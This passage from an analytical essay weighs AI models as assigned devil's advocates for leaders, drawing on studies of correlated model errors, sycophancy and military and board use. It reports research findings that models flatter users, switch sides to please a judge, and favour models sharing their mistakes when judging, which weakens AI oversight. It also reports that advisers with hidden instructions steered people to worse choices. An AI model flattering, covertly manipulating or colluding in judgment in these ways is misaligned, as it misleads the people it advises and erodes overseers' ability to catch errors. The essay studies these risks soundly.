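Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate résumés and then simulated employers that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If 20 employers ranked applicants at random, about 0.3 percent of applicants would get no interviews. When each employer used a randomly chosen model, about 20 percent got none. Some of this agreement is legitimate because some applicants are less suitable, but the result shows that consulting more advisers can add little when they make similar judgments.

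The comparison with random guessing probably exaggerates the problem. Some wrong answers are much more tempting than others, so people taking the same test would also make many of the same mistakes. The answer key may also contain errors, and two models that both gave the right answer to such a question would be counted as making the same mistake. This could partly explain why accurate models appear so similar. Neither point shows that the models are independent, but the figures do not show that models are more alike than human experts are.

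Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, reached a similar conclusion with a different measure. Two accurate models will agree often just because both are usually right, so the researchers subtracted the agreement that one would expect by chance:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

In a simplified version of the measure, suppose two models are each right 90 percent of the time. If their errors were independent, they would both be right on 81 percent of questions and both wrong on 1 percent, for a total of 82 percent. If they are actually both right or both wrong on 91 percent, their similarity is (0.91 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82), or 0.5. The full measure also counts two different wrong answers as disagreement and accounts for the probability each model gives to each answer.

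Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models from a public leaderboard into five groups by accuracy and compared models from different developers within each group. Models in the more accurate groups made more similar mistakes. Question difficulty explained little of this trend, and the researchers did not establish its cause.

They also tested models as judges of other models' answers. All nine judges gave higher scores to models that made mistakes like their own, even after the researchers adjusted for the models' accuracy. One version of Qwen, a Chinese model, judged a smaller Qwen model right 71 percent of the time and a model from Meta right 67 percent of the time. But on multiple-choice versions of the questions, which have a definite answer, the smaller Qwen model scored 41 percent and Meta's scored 51 percent. A judge that shares a debater's mistake cannot recognize it, so replacing the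 human judge with a third model may not correct a mistake that both AI advocates make.

Both studies appeared in the first half of 2025, so they include none of the 2026 models that Vaid tested. Current models are much more accurate, and if the trend has continued, they make fewer mistakes but share a larger proportion of them. This is an extrapolation, and the differences Vaid found in how models follow rules do not show whether it is correct, because two models can behave very differently and still get the same facts wrong. Anyone who plans to use two models to check each other can measure the overlap by giving both a set of questions with known answers from the relevant field and counting the mistakes they share.

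## Would AI advisers arguing opposite sides fail in the same ways?

AI systems assigned to argue opposite sides of a question before a human decision-maker would avoid some of the failures of human dissenters. They have no careers to protect, and an organization can give both sides the same skill and the same documents. But both systems can miss the same fact, and a leader can ignore a machine at least as easily as an aide. Much of this comparison is inferred from evidence about people. Institutions have only recently begun to use AI to question their own plans, and nobody seems to have published a test of AI advocates with officials making real decisions.

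### What institutions have tried

In August 2025 the Swedish prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, told a newspaper that he often used ChatGPT and similar tools for a second opinion (Thanh Danh, 2025, *AI in government?*). One of his questions was "should we think the complete opposite?", which asks the AI to act as a devil's advocate. But when a leader consults the AI alone, nobody who supports the policy has to answer its objections.

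A brigade of the US Army's 101st Airborne Division came closer to organized dissent during a large exercise in Louisiana in April 2026, which three captains from its staff describe for the Modern War Institute. The brigade's executive officer had an AI tool write pointed questions about the staff's plan, such as what would happen to the artillery support if the main attack broke through thirty minutes early. The officer then brought the questions to a planning meeting, where the staff had to address them. The captains call this the most underappreciated of their five uses of AI, but they do not mention any flaw the questions exposed.

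An Army air assault brigade did not let AI write its plan. According to Breaking Defense's *Army Air Assault brigade found AI tools ill-suited to tactical planning* (2026), its commander, Colonel Ryan Bell, said that language models "don't really understand three-dimensional space", but he thought AI could test plans that people had written. Using AI only to test plans would suit devil's advocacy but rule out dialectical inquiry, which needs a full counter-plan.

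A small number of students at the Marine Corps Command and Staff College could use a language model during four planning exercises in 2024 and 2025. In *Human-Machine Planning*, Chapa and Cantu (2025) report that students used it mostly at the start, while analyzing the mission, and later tended to settle questions by talking to each other. Students working in their own specialty often found its answers redundant. Chapa and Cantu recommend fixed checkpoints at which a team has to use the model to test its assumptions. Their surveys and usage records show how often students used the model, but not whether their plans improved.

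*Bots in the boardroom* (Birchall, 2026) reports that company boards also use AI to rehearse meetings and challenge management, often without a formal policy. Probably only a minority of boards do this. Most respondents to a survey described in *How boards are using AI today* (Cooper and Morrison, 2026) did not know whether their directors used AI tools, and boards that did use AI mainly used it to summarize documents and prepare for discussions.

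Other ideas are still proposals. Small Wars Journal's *The Case for Engineering an AI Partner for Intellectual Honesty* (2026), by two retired Army officers, Forrest Woolley and Richard McConnell, calls for an AI "Chief Skeptic" that would make leaders consider rival explanations and attach probabilities to their claims. Garinet and Murphy (2026), in *Red Teaming With AI At The Core Of Military Officer Education*, want AI to play the enemy in officers' war games. A blog series from Thomson Reuters, which sells AI products, recommends a panel of AI personas that disagree with one another. Albania's "AI minister", Diella, is real and much better known, but its job is public procurement, according to AlgorithmWatch's *Could AI Chatbots influence a Government’s Decisions?*

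### Comparing the causes

A failure seen in human advisers will recur with AI advisers only if its cause is also present. The table separates what researchers have measured in AI systems from what they can only infer.

| Problem with human advisers | Would AI advocates have it? | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| They fear for their careers | No, but training can make them too agreeable | Measured in chatbots giving ordinary advice |
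| One side has more skill, staff or information | Skill and effort can be equal, but the available information may still favor one side | Inferred |
| They share a source or an assumption | Yes, especially if they are copies of one model | Measured on test questions and forecasts |
| Listeners discount an assigned critic | Probably | Inferred, mainly from experiments on people |
| Readers get used to constant objections | Yes, perhaps sooner | Inferred |
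| The leader has already decided | Yes, because the cause lies with the leader | Inferred from history |

### From fear to flattery

Language models tend to tell users what they want to hear, a tendency called sycophancy, even though nobody can demote them or leave them out of the next meeting, as President Johnson did with Hubert Humphrey. This happens because developers train models partly on people's ratings of their answers, and people tend to rate agreement highly.

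Lee (2026), in *AI 아첨이란 무엇인가*, summarizes a study that Myra Cheng, Dan Jurafsky and colleagues at Stanford published in *Science* in March 2026. They gave 11 models accounts of personal situations in which people had asked for advice. Human respondents approved of the person's actions 39 percent of the time, and by Lee's reading the models approved about 49 percentage points more often. In an experiment with 2,405 people, participants who had one conversation with a flattering model were surer that they had been right, less willing to apologize, and more trusting of the model.

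*AI in the boardroom* (Neely, 2026) describes an Australian court case in which two shareholders who were also directors had asked ChatGPT, instead of a lawyer, how to remove a third. ChatGPT treated him as an underperforming employee and cited a clause that the company's constitution did not contain. The court found that the two had acted oppressively, and the judge said that ChatGPT "did not prove to be a prudent choice of adviser". A second model assigned to argue for the third director would at least have had a reason to check that the clause existed.

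Flattery does not always make advice harmful, however. Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, tested AI advice on 1,500 people across 30 kinds of decision. The AI was measurably sycophantic and offered more arguments for whatever the person already favored. Yet on average people moved away from their initial leaning, which most experts he surveyed had not expected. Making the AI more sycophantic weakened this effect. He argues that the advice was informative enough to outweigh the flattery. But a president's attachment to his own war plan may be less like most of Schwardmann's tasks than like the Stanford experiment, which measured how people felt about a quarrel they were part of.

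*Artificial Intelligence and Political Advice* (Egorov and Sonin, 2026) shows mathematically why a leader who knows that his adviser flatters him can only partly correct for it. In the paper's model, an AI has more information than the person it advises and values both accuracy and how well off that person feels, so it tilts its advice toward what the person would like to believe. A sophisticated listener can subtract the predictable tilt, but he still learns less because the tilted advice varies less with the facts. If an adviser rates good invasion plans 8 out of 10 and terrible ones 7, subtracting three points from every rating leaves the president with hardly any way to tell them apart.

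Assigning each model a side should reduce the problem, because the instructions then determine what it argues, not the leader's wishes. Carro and colleagues found that models often switched to the side a judge was likely to prefer, but only when they could choose their side and had a description of the judge. A staff member can therefore assign the sides and keep the leader's preference out of the instructions. Kennedy could not have hidden his preference from his cabinet this way. No one has tested the precaution with a political leader, and it would fail if the briefing papers made the leader's preference obvious.

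### Two voices, one channel

Using two copies of the same model, with the same files and time, would remove most of the inequality between advocates that worried Alexander George. Fulbright made one speech against the Bay of Pigs plan, while CIA staff had worked on the plan for months. An AI advocate could have produced a detailed brief for Fulbright's side by the next morning.

AI may also narrow the gap between the people who run an organization and those who are supposed to question them. Jørgensen (2026), in *How AI could raise the standard of corporate governance*, argues that it is starting to do so for company directors, who meet only periodically and depend on what executives show them. She works for a company that serves boards, so she has an interest in the idea, but it is plausible, and it would help an office as small as the Israeli Control Department. However quickly AI can read,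 though, a director or reviewer who uses it still sees only the files that somebody has made available.

Equality has a cost when the advocates are copies, because they will often overlook the same things. Suppose that each of two advisers misses a decisive fact 20 percent of the time. If their errors are independent, both miss it 0.20 × 0.20, or 4 percent of the time, as in George's argument for a second source of information. If their errors are correlated, the figure is higher:

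chance that both miss = p² + r × p × (1 − p)

Here p is each adviser's chance of missing the fact, and r is the correlation between their misses. With a correlation of 0.6, the chance that both miss it is 0.04 + 0.6 × 0.16, or 13.6 percent. The second adviser cuts the risk from 20 percent to 13.6 percent, though the leader may think it has fallen to 4 percent. When one adviser misses the fact, the other misses it 68 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent if their misses were uncorrelated. With a correlation of 1, the second adviser does not reduce the risk.

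The 0.6 is an illustration, but researchers have measured correlations between real models. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked older models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to forecast 568 events whose outcomes were already known. The correlation between their errors averaged 0.77, compared with a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for people, which Spiro cites from earlier research. He concludes that the three models are in effect one forecaster with some noise.

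That comparison probably exaggerates the difference. Spiro calculated each error as the forecast minus the outcome, with the outcome scored 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Two forecasters who answered "50 percent" to everything would have perfectly correlated errors, because both errors are calculated from the same outcomes. Forecasters who know little will therefore have similar errors, and these models were much less accurate than the human crowd on the same questions. A fairer test would compare the models with individual people answering those questions.

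*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) avoids this problem by looking at which wrong answers models chose. When models got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of the questions, compared with 90.5 percent for the best single model.

Buying models from two suppliers does not guarantee independent errors either. Kim and colleagues found that a model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.9 percent of the questions both got wrong, although neither company had announced any direct connection. The pattern may extend to political judgment. ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok will probably all recommend the Japanese Communist Party to a left-leaning voter in Japan who asks which party to support, according to Free Systems' *AI Is A Shitty Political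 Advisor*.

All of these researchers gave the models the same question. Two advocates on opposite sides have different jobs, so each has a reason to search for facts that the other would pass over. This might lower the correlation considerably, but nobody seems to have measured by how much. Assigning opposite sides cannot help if a fact is missing from the files or if neither model recognizes its importance. In October 1973, two models reading Aman's reports could have argued about whether troops were preparing for war or just exercising without learning that the special listening devices were off.

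The Colombian results also suggest a way to get something closer to authentic dissent. At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4 percent of the questions, so the correct answer was nearly always available, even when the vote rejected it. That figure slightly overstates the models' ability, since one of 15 will sometimes be right by luck. Still, an organization could ask several models the same question without assigning sides, then have those that disagree argue for their answers. A model in the minority could make its case instead of just being outvoted, though someone would still have to judge whether it was right.

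### Would officials take an assigned AI seriously?

Charlan Nemeth's participants benefited less from a devil's advocate than from an authentic dissenter who used the same words. An AI advocate is always playing a part, so officials might discount it in the same way. There is very little direct evidence of this. One participant in the small Korean experiment admitted to ignoring the AI, but that person was not an official making a government decision.

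Other evidence suggests that people can trust AI advice too much. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) summarizes an experiment by Sahand Sabour, June Liu and colleagues. Their 233 participants rated the options in everyday decisions, such as which fitness tracker to buy, before and after consulting an AI. Two of the AI advisers had hidden instructions to promote a worse option, and one of these also used established influence tactics. They multiplied the odds that people would prefer the worse option by about five to eight. In the financial decisions, 79 percent of participants called the adviser that used influence tactics helpful, and 87 percent said the same of the other.

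Those participants thought the adviser was on their side, whereas an AI advocate says openly that it is arguing a case. People may well trust the first kind of adviser too much and the second too little. Researchers could test this by showing officials the same written argument and telling some that it is a colleague's view, others that it is an AI's own assessment, and the rest that an AI wrote it after being assigned that side.

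The effect of discounting an advocate's arguments also depends on who argues the other side. In Nemeth's experiments only the dissenter was playing a role, so any discount counted against the dissent. If two AI advocates argue, readers may discount both equally and compare what is left. But if an AI attacks a plan written by officials, the plan has sincere human supporters and the criticism does not. The American brigade used AI this way, but partly avoided the problem by having an officer bring the questions to the meeting. When a respected officer asks a question, the others are likely to treat it as the officer's own.

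### Unlimited objections

A human devil's advocate can write only so many papers, and readers can judge partly from the effort how much the writer cares. A model can produce objections to every plan, every day, with almost no effort from anyone. When a critic objects to every plan, readers can't take an objection as a sign that a plan is flawed, and AI makes that kind of critic much easier to supply. Suppose a model lists forty objections to a plan and two of them matter. An official who has time to check only five, chosen at random, has slightly less than a one-in-four chance of checking at least one of the two.

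Some of the forty objections will also be wrong. During the Louisiana exercise, the three captains saw AI tools produce plausible but false names for lines and points on the map and miscalculate travel times by thirty to sixty minutes. The section chiefs caught these errors because they checked everything. Staff who have to check dozens of objections this thoroughly will probably start skimming.

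AI does have one advantage that no human office has had. An agency could run a model on a thousand old assessments, count how often it objected to the sound ones and the mistaken ones, and then set it to object only when an error seems fairly likely. The agency would have to use cases the model could not have read about. Spiro flagged 27 percent of his questions because the models had probably seen the outcomes in training. Classified assessments would avoid much of this problem, if the outcomes had not been in the news.

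### A leader who has decided

*The Case for Multiple Advocacy in Making Foreign Policy* notes that George Reedy, once President Johnson's press secretary, firmly doubted that a devil's advocate could be effective. His doubt applies equally to an AI adviser. Trump went ahead with the attack on Iran after hearing his vice president call it a bad idea, and a well-argued case from an AI probably wouldn't have stopped him either.

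An AI advocate is weaker than a human one in one respect, because an executive can ignore it without risking a resignation or an institution's opposition. General Ridgway had the Army behind him when he argued against intervening at Dien Bien Phu, and a cabinet secretary who is ignored can resign.

That weakness might make some leaders more willing to listen. Tyler Jost argues that leaders avoid well-informed institutions partly because those institutions can punish them. An AI cannot lead a coup or testify at an impeachment, and a president can hear its objections without an adviser losing face. This could matter to a leader who is undecided and afraid of leaks. That is speculation, though, and the leader would still have to trust everyone who could read the records.

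### The arguments for and against

Woolley and McConnell make the most enthusiastic case for an AI critic. They say it would have been "the one incorruptible voice in the room" when investors met the founder of Theranos, the fraudulent blood-testing company. The best version of the argument is more modest. Governments rarely prepare a full case against their own plans because it takes weeks of skilled work and the people who do it make enemies. AI advocates don't get tired, can argue either side equally well and have no patron to protect, so they could make a detailed opposing case a routine part of every major decision.

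Woolley and McConnell also claim that their Chief Skeptic would have dismantled the case that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction, by making officials consider that Saddam Hussein was bluffing. But they are judging with hindsight, and the AI would have read the same faulty intelligence as everyone else. The method they want it to use, the analysis of competing hypotheses, has also done poorly in experiments. "Incorruptible" is too strong a word for a system whose behavior depends on its training and instructions.

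In *What Happens When AI Is the President's Advisor?* (2026), the political scientist Keren Yarhi-Milo warns that AI could make leaders' judgment worse by returning their own assumptions to them "with the authority of objective analysis". The Atlantic Council's *AI agents promise a life free from friction* (2026) adds that fluent answers can create false certainty when they leave out doubts and reasoning. The three captains saw this in their own staff work and called it "hidden confidence". A former Pentagon official, writing for Just Security, notes that experienced officials learned by doing the analysis themselves, and asks whether the country wants national security staff who only check a machine's output.

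A debate between two AI advocates answers part of Yarhi-Milo's objection, because at least one of them has to argue against the leader's assumptions. But it could also become a ritual, and a more convincing one than its predecessors. A leader could hold a polished debate before every decision, keep the transcript as proof that he had heard both sides, and stop inviting the officials who disagree with him. Thomson's colleagues in the Johnson administration took similar comfort in listening to George Ball, although Ball, unlike an AI advocate, could complain about being used this way.

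Both arguments are mostly predictions. The argument for AI advocates seems stronger where nobody would otherwise argue the opposing side, or where a human dissenter lacks the staff to prepare a case. The argument against them is stronger where they would replace people who hold the opposing view and know things that aren't written down.

### Who would be the custodian?

Someone has to choose the question, assign the sides, supply the documents and decide when the argument is over. In George's system, this is the custodian's job. These choices matter even more with AI advocates, because a model seldom refuses a badly framed question or raises the problem with someone outside the debate.

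The leader could run the debate himself, as Kristersson apparently does. This is quick and private, but he can word the question to suit his preference, or run the debate repeatedly and remember the version he liked. In a judgment on the directors of the casino company Star Entertainment, an Australian court accepted that directors use AI to get through their papers, but criticized the "quiet normalisation of private reliance" on it without any agreed policy. Neely admits that this judgment and the one about the ousted shareholder are thin evidence of where the law is going. Private use is a practical problem for organized dissent because colleagues cannot correct a bias in a debate they never saw.

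The supplier already does part of the custodian's work, because the way it trains a model affects which arguments the model finds and how strongly it puts them. The Foundation for American Innovation warns that a few companies could gain great power by slightly biasing the answers they give to offices in every branch of government. It also worries about models with secret loyalties. Sabour and Liu's experiment shows that users can fail to notice a hidden aim even in a short conversation about fitness trackers. Using advocates from rival suppliers would make deliberate bias harder, but it would do less to prevent mistakes that the models share.

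Another model could manage the debate as its custodian and might notice when one side left an argument unanswered. But Goel and colleagues found that AI judges gave higher marks to models that made mistakes like their own, so an AI custodian could miss the same gap that both advocates missed.

That leaves a member of the leader's staff, the arrangement closest to George's. This person would need to keep the instructions and transcripts where others could inspect them, withhold the leader's preference from the models, and look for people who know things that aren't in the files. The Dutch devil's advocate, whose office already checks algorithms, has some of the right skills. The job would still have the weakness Destler found in George's custodian, because a staff member can arrange an excellent debate between two models but has no power to make a president listen to it.
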